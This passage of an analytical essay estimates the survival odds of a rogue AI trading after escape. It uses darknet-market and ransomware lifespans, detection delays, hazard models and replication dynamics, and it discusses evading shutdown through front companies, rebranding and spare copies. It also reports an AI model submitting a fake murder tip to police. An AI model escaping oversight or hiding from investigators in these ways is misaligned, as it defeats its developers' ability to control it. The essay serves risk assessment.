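*Drugs and the darknet*, a report by the European Union's drugs and police agencies (EMCDDA and Europol, 2017), dated 103 darknet markets by their first and last known sales. The markets lasted 8.5 months on average. The median was almost certainly lower, because only three lasted more than three years, while 78 lasted less than one year, including 14 that lasted less than a month. Some of the 78 were new markets still open when the count ended. The rest, about 70% of the 103, closed in their first year, compared with 20.4% of new American establishments.

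Other estimates are longer. *Dark Web*, a page from the United Nations drugs office (UNODC), gives an average life of one year and four months for markets between 2010 and 2023. *Get Rich or Keep Tryin'* (Booij, Verburgh and colleagues, 2021) puts the typical life at two years. The choice of markets may explain part of the difference, since leaving out the smallest and shortest-lived ones raises the average.

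*Examining the activities and careers of ransomware criminal groups* (Whelan, Bright and colleagues, 2025) draws on a security company's records of 865 attacks on organizations in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom from 2020 to 2022. The median group was active for 1.36 years, or 1.76 years among the most active 30%. The records cover only three years, so they understate the length of the longest careers. A group that moved on to victims in other countries would also appear defunct.

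Newer groups seem to disappear faster. *Threat Actors Surge*, by the security company Black Kite, compares groups over observation periods of equal length. Groups that first appeared between April and September 2024 had a median life of 12.8 months, compared with 4.9 months for those that first appeared in the same months of 2025.

| Source | Organizations | Period | Typical life |
|---|---|---|---|
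| *Drugs and the darknet* | 103 darknet markets | 2010–2017 | Mean 8.5 months |
| UNODC | Darknet markets | 2010–2023 | Mean 16 months |
| Whelan and colleagues | Ransomware groups in four countries | 2020–2022 | Median 16 months |
| Black Kite | New ransomware groups | First seen April–September 2025 | Median 4.9 months |

On any of these figures, illegal organizations have much shorter lives than ordinary firms, half of which survive for about five years.

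### New names for old groups

A group recorded as dead may only have changed its name. The ransomware group DarkSide vanished in 2021 after attacking the Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline. Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues (2024) say in *What To Do Against Ransomware?* that it had rebranded as BlackMatter, BlackCat or both. Whelan and colleagues' data list BlackCat as a separate group, with 26 attacks in 2022. The data also list LockBit, LockBit 2.0 and LockBit 3.0 separately, though Whelan and colleagues elsewhere treat them as versions of one group. They acknowledge that rebranding affected their results.

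The effect on lifespans is easy to work out. Suppose that after a share r of recorded closures the same people return under another name. If L is the average life of a name, and we ignore any gap between names, the average life of the group behind it is

L / (1 − r)

If L is 8.5 months, a group lasts 17 months on average when half of all closures are name changes, and more than three and a half years when 80% are. Meurs and colleagues found 19 rebrandings among 134 ransomware groups. If every group had closed once, r would be about 14%, and a group would last only about 10 months on average. But they searched mainly in security companies' blogs, so they would have missed any name change that nobody noticed.

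Meurs and colleagues argue that ransomware groups have a reason to tell people when they change their name. Victims pay more readily when they believe the group will unlock their files, and a group that hid its history would have to earn that trust again. This makes the number of known rebrandings a better guide to the real number than one might expect. A rogue AI that sold translations through a front company would have no such reason, since it could win customers for a new agency without mentioning the old one.

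A familiar name can also make an organization seem to have lasted longer than it did. EMCDDA's *Darknet markets ecosystem* (2018), a timeline of the same 103 markets, shows Silk Road 2.0 opening 35 days after the original Silk Road closed, and Silk Road 3.0 opening 35 days after 2.0 closed. Anyone can reuse a famous name, so these should not be counted as one organization that survived two closures.

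Groups that nobody noticed are missing from the data. Meurs and colleagues built their dataset from the pages where ransomware groups publish the names of victims, usually after negotiations fail, so a group whose victims all paid promptly might never appear. The missing groups probably include some that gave up after a week and others that ran quietly for years, so we can't tell whether leaving them out makes the average life look too long or too short. The unnoticed groups that lasted matter most for judging a rogue AI's chances, and they are also the hardest to count.

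### How often the police are responsible

The police closed only a minority of the markets. *Drugs and the darknet* gives the reasons for 89 closures:

| Reason | Closures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exit scam (the operators vanished with customers' money) | 31 | 35% |
| Voluntary exit | 24 | 27% |
| Police action | 14 | 16% |
| Hack or exposure | 11 | 12% |
| Scam or hack, unclear which | 2 | 2% |
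| Unknown | 7 | 8% |

The 103 markets traded for a combined 73 years or so (103 × 8.5 months). Police closed fourteen of them, a rate of 0.19 per market per year. At that rate, a market that faced no other danger would have had about a 17% chance of being closed by the police within a year (1 − e^(−0.19)). That is slightly below the 20.4% chance that a new American establishment closes in its first year for any reason.

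However, 17% may understate the threat from the police, since some operators who retired or ran off with the money presumably did so because they feared arrest. Booij and colleagues attribute the markets' short lives to the constant battle between their administrators and law enforcement. If every voluntary exit and exit scam were an escape from the police, the rate would be 0.95 a year, and a market would have about a 61% chance of closing within a year because of the police. The true figure is probably well below that, because an operator who holds other people's money has a motive to steal it even without the threat of arrest.

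Police closures also come in bursts. One operation, Onymous, closed nine of the markets on the timeline, making it the kind of shared cause that reduces the value of extra copies. Ceci, Spagnoletti and Prencipe (2025), in *Gatekeeping in Online Markets*, studied 56 darknet markets from 2013 to 2018. Markets that were open during Onymous or a second large operation, Bayonet, had a hazard six to nine times as high as the others, after adjusting for differences such as size and rules for sellers. An average of 17% a year therefore combines long quiet periods with a few very dangerous weeks.

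Even a successful police action often fails to end a group. Meurs and colleagues collected 29 interventions against ransomware groups, such as arrests, sanctions and server seizures, and 17 of them targeted a group that was still active. Eight of those groups carried on, seven stopped and two changed their names. Those that carried on usually attacked fewer victims afterwards. Seven is an upper limit on the number that actually stopped, because Meurs and colleagues assumed that a group had stopped once it named no more victims.

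At least 105 of the 134 groups faced no recorded intervention. The police were more likely to act against groups with many victims, especially large companies. One officer told Meurs and colleagues that smaller groups "are not that interesting". Small firms are more likely than large ones to run out of money, but small criminal groups seem less likely to attract the police. An AI actor could face both risks in turn, because it would be financially weakest while it was too small to attract much attention, and would draw more attention as its finances improved.

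*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) examined 24 closures among 31 markets and found that each affected the volume of trade only temporarily, because the business moved elsewhere. Similarly, if there were many rogue AIs, shutting one down might leave its customers and human helpers free to deal with another.

### Whether the danger grows with age

A new firm usually becomes safer as it gets older. Ceci and colleagues found the opposite for darknet markets. They fitted a curve of the form

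h(t) = h₀ × e^(γt)

where t is the market's age in months, h₀ is the hazard at the start and γ (gamma) is the rate at which it grows. Their estimates of γ range from 0.051 to 0.08, so the hazard doubles every nine to fourteen months.

The simple counts in *Drugs and the darknet* don't show the steady rise in risk with age that Ceci and colleagues found. About 70% of the markets closed in their first year, but only 11 of the 25 that reached one year (44%) closed in the second, and six of the 12 that reached two years (50%) closed in the third. Sorting could explain the difference, since it can hide a risk that rises with age, and Ceci and colleagues' method adjusts for some of the differences between markets. But they dropped 25 of the 81 markets they knew of because information was missing. If the dropped markets were mostly short-lived, the remaining data would understate the early hazard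 and make the rise look steeper than it was.

There are good reasons to expect the risk of shutdown to rise over time. Investigators accumulate evidence, and they keep most of it even when a market has a profitable month. Ceci and colleagues also describe how a growing market attracts thieves and hackers, although market size made no significant difference to survival in their statistics. If an AI traded through a front, each customer, payment and supplier would similarly add to the evidence an investigator could find, even as profits built up its savings and made bankruptcy less likely.

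### How an AI actor differs from a criminal group

A darknet market has to advertise that it sells illegal goods, because buyers would not find it otherwise. A rogue AI could sell legal work such as translation. Although the seller would be unlawful, customers who received a good translation would have nothing to report to the police. Its closest human counterpart may be a fugitive who works as a decorator under a false name. There is no data on how long such businesses last, because the successful ones look like any other decorating business. A rogue AI that supported itself by fraud or ransomware would have victims, so the record of illegal organizations would be a better guide to its survival.

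Some of the most common reasons for closure also don't apply to an AI. More than a quarter of the darknet markets closed by choice, and a criminal who has made enough money may well want to retire. An AI that needs money for some continuing purpose would have little reason to stop. It might still run an exit scam, but it would survive the closure and take the money into its next business. Leaving out exit scams and voluntary exits removes 55 of the 89 closures and cuts the closure rate from 1.2 to about 0.47 a year. At that rate, 63% of markets would survive a year instead of 30%.

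This adjustment is probably too generous to the AI, because it would face some greater dangers than criminal groups do. Many ransomware criminals live in countries that are unlikely to prosecute them. Few governments would knowingly tolerate an escaped AI on servers in their territory, though a government might hope to use it. The police leave small criminal groups alone because there are too many to pursue. They might treat a single escaped AI as urgent even if it had earned only a few hundred dollars, and its developer would also have reasons to look for it.

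Stopping a rogue AI would also differ from stopping a ransomware group. Arresting some of the group's members removes people with rare skills and frightens the rest. Police can't arrest an AI, and fear might not affect it in the same way. But the AI depends on companies that can act faster than a court. A bank can freeze money the AI holds through a front, and a hosting company can close its compute account within minutes of learning that the customer is a rogue AI.

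So the slow step in shutting down a rogue AI may not be the same as for a darknet market. Anyone can find darknet markets, since websites list their addresses, but the police spend months or years finding out who runs them. With a fronted actor, the hard part would be noticing that an ordinary-looking small firm has a rogue AI behind it. After that, its suppliers could do much to shut it down. An open actor would have neither kind of protection, which suggests it would not last nearly as long as a darknet market.

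### Unauthorized agents inside AI companies

AI companies are the first place where anyone might notice a rogue AI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored them.

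METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It examined what harm the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments, but could not make them robust enough to withstand serious security and monitoring.

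The study was a pilot, and METR acknowledges its limits. Any company could have withdrawn without the public learning of it, and the companies could remove or anonymize their own confidential information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. But the companies had no right to approve the published report, and METR stands by it.

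An unauthorized deployment inside a company is not yet an AI actor, because it runs on its developer's computers and doesn't need to trade. The developer controls all of those machines and can search them or switch them off. An actor in the open market has to cover its own costs, but no single organization can search everywhere it might be. METR's finding is therefore little evidence of how long an escaped AI would survive as a trader. It is more relevant to whether such an AI would exist at all, because an unauthorized deployment could be the stage before an escape.

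The finding is also becoming outdated. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. Models are also getting better at hacking in tests. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger models have come out since.

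The test shows that models have become better at breaking in, which could help an unauthorized deployment spread, but not that they could stay unnoticed afterwards while security staff looked for them.

### How long it takes to notice

An incident Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 gives one measurement of how long unauthorized behaviour can go unnoticed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the model found a police form for information about an unsolved murder and filled it in with an invented tip. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

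An Anthropic AI model sent Philadelphia police a fake murder tip dated 18 July, and Anthropic published its report on 9 October, 83 days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized the company for taking two months to tell them about the incident. The police had flagged the tip as spam and never investigated it. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

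Two months is a long time, given that the model was running in its own developer's test and, as far as anyone has reported, wasn't trying to hide. It is also longer than the several weeks that the escaped agent in *Signals in the Noise* spends collecting computing power. But a single form does little damage, and people would probably react sooner to missing money or an unexplained server bill. This is also only one case, and behaviour that nobody has discovered yet has no recorded delay, so an average of known cases would underestimate how long detection takes.

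The length of the delay matters a great deal to an actor's chances of surviving. Suppose that people take D months on average to notice an AI actor, that each discovery has a chance f of ending it, and that an actor which escapes has to be found all over again. If it faces no other danger, its chance of surviving a year is

e^(−12f / D)

Seven of the 17 interventions against active ransomware groups led the group to stop, which would put f at 41%. At that rate, 8% of actors would survive a year if discovery took two months on average, 66% if it took a year, and 81% if it took two years.

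Neither number comes from an AI actor, and f could be much higher for one. A ransomware group can rebuild its website after the police seize it, whereas a fronted actor might lose its company, bank account and host on the same day. With f at 90%, only 41% of actors would survive a year, even if discovery took a year on average. An actor that kept spare copies elsewhere could lower f, if finding one copy didn't lead investigators to the others.

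## From failure rates to an estimate of survival odds

An AI actor can go broke or lose everything to an investigator, and avoiding one danger doesn't protect it from the other. A simple model can combine the two by starting with the failure rates of ordinary firms, adjusting them for the actor's circumstances, and adding the risk that somebody deliberately shuts the actor down.

### The model

Of the new American establishments that the Bureau of Labor Statistics followed from 2013, 79.6% survived their first year. The model needs this figure as a continuous hazard, a rate that applies at every moment of the year. At a constant hazard h, the share that survives a year is e^(−h), so

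h = −ln(0.796) = 0.228

Continuous hazards from independent dangers add up, whereas yearly percentages don't (two separate 50% risks leave a 25% chance of survival, not zero). The model is

h = 0.228k + d

S(t) = e^(−ht)

where k is a factor for business conditions, d is the yearly hazard of deliberate shutdown, and S(t) is the chance of surviving t years. An ordinary new firm has k = 1 and d = 0, and for such a firm the model gives back 79.6%.

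The base rate already includes failures caused by lack of cash, lack of legitimacy and unreliable suppliers, so adding separate hazards for them would count them twice. The 20.4% of new firms that close in their first year include joiners whose customers pay late and cafés that lose their leases. If we gave each of the three causes a hazard of 0.1 and added them all to the base hazard of 0.228, we would predict that only 59% of ordinary new firms survive their first year, when in fact 79.6% do.

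The multiplier k accounts for how much stronger or weaker these causes are for the actor than for a firm. Suppose half of all closures come from lack of cash, a fifth from lack of legitimacy, a tenth from trouble with suppliers, and a fifth from owners who retire or take a job. Suppose also that the actor has the same cash risk as a firm, ten times the legitimacy risk, and five times the supplier risk, and never retires or takes a job. Then k is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 0, or 3. These numbers are invented, and even the shares for ordinary firms are hard to measure.

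Deliberate shutdown needs its own term because the risk of it is close to zero for ordinary firms, and multiplying that risk would still give a number close to zero. Money also does little to prevent it, as Qu and colleagues observe. The two terms can overlap, though. When a host closes an account, the loss belongs in k if the reason is an unpaid bill and in d if the reason is that the host has found a rogue AI.

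### Three illustrations

The following cases are illustrations, not estimates.

In the first case, an open actor has a k of 4 and a shutdown hazard, d, of 2 per year, which would by itself end the actor after six months on average. The total hazard is 2.91 per year, so the actor has a 5% chance of surviving a year.

In the second case, a fronted actor has a k of 2 and a d of 0.5. This d is between the low and high estimates of the danger police pose to darknet markets. The actor's chance of surviving a year is 38%.

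In the third case, a fronted actor with its own weights and very low costs has a k of 0.5 and a d of 0.1. Its chance of survival is 81%, slightly better than an ordinary new firm's.

The table shows these three cases on the diagonal, along with the other combinations.

| Business factor (k) | Shutdown hazard 0.1 | Shutdown hazard 0.5 | Shutdown hazard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 54% | 12% |
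| 2 | 57% | 38% | 9% |
| 4 | 36% | 24% | 5% |

The base rate affects the estimate much less than the guesses for k and d do. KTVZ's *A closer look at the state of small business survival* reports that first-year survival has ranged from about 75% to 85% since 1994. Using these extremes in place of 79.6% puts the second case between 34% and 44%, while varying the guesses for k and d puts the result between 5% and 81%. Better business statistics would therefore hardly narrow the estimate.

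The guess for d matters more than the guess for k over these ranges. Raising d from 0.1 to 2 cuts the chance of survival by a factor of almost seven, while raising k from 0.5 to 4 cuts it by a factor of just over two. It would therefore be most useful to learn how quickly people notice a rogue AI and how often they stop it.

One input may also rise as the other falls. An actor that turns down video calls and avoids hosts that ask questions lowers its d but loses business, which raises its k. An actor that trades boldly raises its d and lowers its k. Such actors would be nearer the table's 36% and 12% corners, and the extremes of 5% and 81% would be less likely.

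Someone who didn't know which of the three cases was right might give each a one-third chance. The average chance of surviving the first year would then be 42%. An actor that survived it would have a 64% chance of surviving the second, even if the hazard in each case were constant, because its survival would be evidence that it was in one of the better cases. The same sorting effect makes old firms look safer than young ones.

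### Choosing the past cases

For an open actor, darknet markets might be a better starting point than ordinary firms. About 30% of them survived a year, but this figure already includes closures by the police. Adding a shutdown hazard of 0.5 would cut it to 18% and count those closures twice. An estimate that starts from illegal organizations should add only the dangers that an AI faces and a criminal group doesn't, such as a developer trying to recover its model.

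A reference class works best for a typical member. An insurer can price fire cover for an ordinary house from past fires, but those records are less useful for a house full of fireworks. In *The Nature of Firm Growth*, Pugsley, Sedlacek and Sterk used employment records for the population of American businesses and attributed most of the difference in firms' growth to what the firms were like at the start, rather than to what happened to them later. Applying this to survival is a further step, but if it holds there too, the average survival rate is a poor guide for an entrant that starts out very different from the rest.

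An AI actor starts out very different from any firm in the data, so the true k could lie well outside the range from 0.5 to 4. A narrower class of firms, such as online businesses with no staff, would have costs and customers more like the actor's, but none would have an owner that could copy itself or that the authorities would want to delete.

### Whether a year is the right unit

Statisticians count firm deaths by the year, but a rogue AI might achieve its goal in much less time. In the first and worst of the three cases, the AI has a 78% chance of surviving one month and a 48% chance of surviving three. In the second case, the chances are 92% and 79%. Low odds of surviving a year offer little protection against a plan that takes several weeks, like the one in *Signals in the Noise*.

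Speed could also make an actor's business fail sooner. The profitable trader with $10,000 in the earlier ruin example has a 45% chance of ever running out of money, and a 35% chance of doing so in the first year. If it does ten times as much of the same business each month, its average gain and the square of its volatility both rise tenfold. Its chance of ever running out stays at 45%, but it now has a 35% chance of doing so in about the first five weeks. An actor that survived those weeks would have already passed through most of its risk of ruin.

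Other processes that affect the actor would run at a human pace. Customers take time to find a new seller, however fast it works. In Masumori and colleagues' OpenLife experiment, the agent sami made its first sale on day 85 and took about another day to notice it. Banks and investigators also work at their own pace, although an actor that does ten times the business leaves ten times as many records for them to find.

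A single annual hazard rate combines business risk, which grows with the number of jobs, and shutdown risk, which grows with time. It would be better to measure the first per job and the second per month, but there are no statistics on firm closures per job.

### Which AIs would try

The model treats the actor as randomly chosen, but the AIs that tried to trade alone would be a selected group. A capable AI might stay on its developer's machines, where computing is free, until its prospects improved. Or it might steal what it needed, or persuade a rich organization to shelter it. The AIs that went into business early could be the ones that misjudged their chances or had no better option.

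titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, made a similar argument about AI attacks on humanity. In the simplest version, 1,000 hostile AIs each guess how many years they need to prepare. The right answer is 10, and their guesses average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. The first attack typically comes after about 3.8 years, because the most overconfident AI goes first. With ten AIs it comes after about 7.5 years, which is still too early. With only three, there is a fair chance that the first attack is well prepared.

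In another simulation, the AIs appear over five years, and the later ones are more capable and better at judging their chances. The first attack comes within 1.7 years in half of the runs, and it is typically more than seven years premature. titotal chose all these numbers to illustrate the point and warns against taking them seriously.

The argument may apply more strongly to trade than to attacks. Even a reckless AI has reason to hesitate before an attack, because a failed attack is conspicuous and the AI could lose everything. An overconfident AI has less reason to hold back from starting a translation agency, since a failure would cost a few hundred dollars and attract little notice.

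Waiting is also risky. The essay *Can the AI afford to wait* points out that further training might change an AI's goals, or its developer might abandon the model. It suggests estimating a yearly "death rate" for AI projects. Suppose an AI would have a 38% chance of surviving a year if it left now, and an 81% chance if it left a year later. Waiting would be better unless the chance of losing its opportunity in the meantime was more than about 52%. An AI that expected its developer to replace it next month might therefore leave early, even if it was capable and judged its odds well.

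In the comments on the essay, one reader expected some AIs to try to take over early, whether or not it made sense. Another replied that any system with a real chance of succeeding would probably reason well about when to act. Both could be right, since the first is describing weaker systems than the second.

If weak AIs do try first, early failures would be a poor guide to later attempts. If 90 of 100 attempts were by weak actors with a 5% chance of surviving a year, and ten were by capable ones with an 81% chance, about 13 would survive, and eight of those would be capable. The 13% average would describe neither group, and it would become more misleading as the share of capable actors rose. titotal worries that clumsy early attacks could lull people into thinking there was no threat, and a run of bankrupt rogue AIs might have the same effect.

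### Surviving without growing

Even an accurate survival rate would not measure how dangerous the survivors were. An AI that earns enough each month to pay for one server has survived, but it may be no more able to harm people than it was when it started.

Most firms that survive stay small. *High Growth Young Firms* (Haltiwanger, Jarmin and colleagues, 2017) reports that most American start-ups close within ten years and that the median survivor creates no jobs. A small fraction grow fast and create most of the jobs that start-ups add in the long run. Hurst and Pugsley (2011) also found that most surviving new firms don't grow much. The owners of between a third and half of new businesses say they sell an existing product or service in an existing market, as a new plumber does.

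*Firm Growth and Stagnation in the United States* gives more recent figures from US Census Bureau data. In 2020, 45% of firms aged one to five had almost exactly the same number of staff as a year earlier. The share of firms in this age group whose staff grew by more than about 130% in a year fell from 7.4% in 1985 to under 4.5% before the pandemic. Even growth this fast can be small in absolute terms, since a firm that goes from one employee to three qualifies.

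Growth in the average survivor can hide a decline in the group's total. American establishments that opened in the year to March 1994 and survived until 2017 had more than doubled in average size. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures also imply that all the establishments that opened that year, taken together, employed 44% fewer people in 2017 than at the start, because the survivors' growth didn't make up for the closures. Rogue AIs could similarly control less money in total each year while the average survivor grew richer.

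These figures may understate how much an AI actor would grow. Many owners start a business to be their own boss and are content once it supports them. An AI that wanted money for some larger purpose would keep expanding. Staff numbers are also a poor measure of growth for a business that has no staff. An AI can add capacity by renting another server, which is easier than hiring and training someone.

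But some firms stay small because they can't find more customers at a profitable price, however much they want to grow. If Pugsley and colleagues are right that differences in growth are mostly there from the start, copies of one model may nearly all have the potential to grow fast, or nearly all lack it. A 4.5% share of fast growers among firms would then be a poor guide to the share among copies.

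### How long catching up would take

Xu and Shulman approach the question of danger by asking how long a rogue AI would need to match its former developer. The employee in their hedge-fund comparison starts out 10,000 times poorer than the fund and, they say, would need 13 years to catch up even at twice the fund's yearly growth rate. The general formula is

t = ln(G) / ln((1 + a) / (1 + b))

where G is how many times richer the rival is, a is the newcomer's yearly growth rate and b is the rival's.

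The figure of 13 years is correct only if the employee's money doubles relative to the fund's every year, since 2 multiplied by itself 13 times is about 10,000. A commenter called Hoagy pointed out that if the fund earned 5% a year and the employee 10%, catching up would take about 189 years. (The correct figure is about 198, because the employee's money would grow relative to the fund's by a factor of 1.10/1.05 each year, slightly less than the 1.05 Hoagy used.) On those returns, a rogue AI that relied on reinvesting its profits would not threaten its developer for generations.

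Xu and Shulman think that counting the fund's secret strategies could raise the employee's share from 0.01% to nearer 10%, which would shrink the gap from 10,000-fold to tenfold. The employee would then catch up in about a quarter of the time. The wait would fall from 13 years to just over three if the employee's wealth doubles relative to the fund's each year, and from 198 years to about 50 if the employee earns 10% a year and the fund 5%.

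Xu and Shulman also explain why a rogue AI's weights, its equivalent of the strategies, might be worth so much. Investors who saw powerful AI coming would spend heavily to build it, until the expected return on training a model fell to perhaps threefold rather than thirtyfold. A leading model would then be worth something like what it cost to train. If investors also expected AI to do most of the world's work, its value could be a large share of the world's wealth.

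In the survival model, the odds depend heavily on the starting gap. If hazards stayed constant, an actor in the most favourable of the three cases would have a 6% chance of lasting the 13 years and a 49% chance of lasting the three. In the middle case, those chances would be about three in a million and 4%. Constant hazards are too pessimistic over such long periods, because ordinary firms' risk of failure falls with age. Even so, an AI that had to catch up by trading alone would probably fail before it did, unless its capability was worth far more than its cash and it could turn that capability into income.

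An actor might also grow by taking money from investors. Hoagy noted that investment firms can grow much faster than their returns when clients give them more money, citing the asset manager BlackRock. A fronted actor with good results might attract investors, but an open one almost certainly could not.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, shared Hobson's objection to comparing resources at all. He cited three conquistadors (Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso) who each defeated far larger forces, and argued that three such cases from one small region in one generation are too many to be luck. He added that the copy of the AI still inside the developer might refuse to work or quietly undermine its owner's plans, which would make the developer's resources worth less than they seemed. The three cases show that a small force with the right advantages can beat a large one, but not how often this happens,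 because the list leaves out the expeditions that failed.

### One survivor among many

Another reply to the argument from firm mortality is that one survivor could be enough, even if most AI actors failed. In *AI 2027 rogue replication timeline*, a fictional scenario, governments catch many rogue AIs but can't eliminate them all without shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much.

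This reply assumes that there are many attempts, that they don't all fail for the same reason, and that early failures don't make later attempts much harder. A shared cause of failure would remove most of the benefit of making many attempts, as the earlier example of a hundred copies showed. The reply also assumes that the survivor is or can become dangerous, although most surviving firms never grow much.

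Surviving copies can also multiply. In the first of the three cases, a copy lasts only about four months on average. If each copy earned enough to start an average of four new ones a year, it would start about 1.4 in its lifetime, so the population would tend to grow even though only 5% of copies last a year. By a standard result in probability theory, the chance that a line beginning with one copy eventually dies out is the death rate divided by the birth rate, here 2.91 / 4, or 73%. With ten copies at the start, the chance that every line dies out is 0.73 to the tenth power, or about 4%.

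Ecologists have long studied populations of this kind, and some researchers have begun to apply ecological models to AI. In a paper published by the research organization RAND, Geist and colleagues present three risk indicators that can be used to assess risk without a record of past AI failures. But these indicators are not survival rates and can't replace the missing values of k and d.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a group of agents that gains members by breaking into computers and loses them when budgets run out, access ends, or people detect them and shut them down. If the agents work separately, whether the group grows or shrinks depends on how capable each agent is and not on the group's size. If they work together, a larger group succeeds more often, so a small group may shrink while a large group of the same agents grows.

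In one example, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of its attempts but needs to succeed in 20% to replace its losses. The group would need about 463 agents to grow, so anyone who safety-tested only 16 would wrongly conclude the model was harmless. Crawley and Tanaka describe this as a toy model and have not fitted it to data on real populations. They also assume that a larger group is no easier to detect, though they mention that it might be.

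Traders might not benefit from a larger group in the same way. Copies could warn one another about dishonest suppliers, but they would also compete for the same customers, so a larger group might do worse. Crawley and Tanaka measure time in attempts rather than years, so yearly growth also depends on how long a round takes. A group that grows by 1% per round grows by 13% in a year if each round takes a month, and almost 38-fold if each takes a day. Their equation tracks the average size of the group, so it leaves out the bad luck that often wipes out small groups.

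Biologists have data on small founding groups from animals and plants that people released outside their native range. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* pooled many such studies and found that larger releases were more likely to establish a lasting population. Release size mattered most between 10 and 100 individuals. But *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* looked at 227 releases of two to ten birds, 28% of which succeeded, and found no relationship between the number released and success.

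We can use the bird data to check whether extra attempts make success nearly certain. Releases of two birds succeeded 27% of the time. If a release of ten birds were like five independent releases of two, at least one pair should have succeeded 79% of the time. Only four of the 17 releases of ten birds succeeded, or 24%. The sample is small and the species varied, but we would expect this result if birds released together shared the same dangers, such as the wrong climate or a local predator.

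In the rogue replication scenario, governments go after the most harmful AIs first, which affects how dangerous a survivor would be. If real governments did the same, many survivors would be AIs that did too little damage to be worth pursuing. The rest would be harmful AIs that were unusually good at hiding, and a count of survivors would not show how many of those there were.
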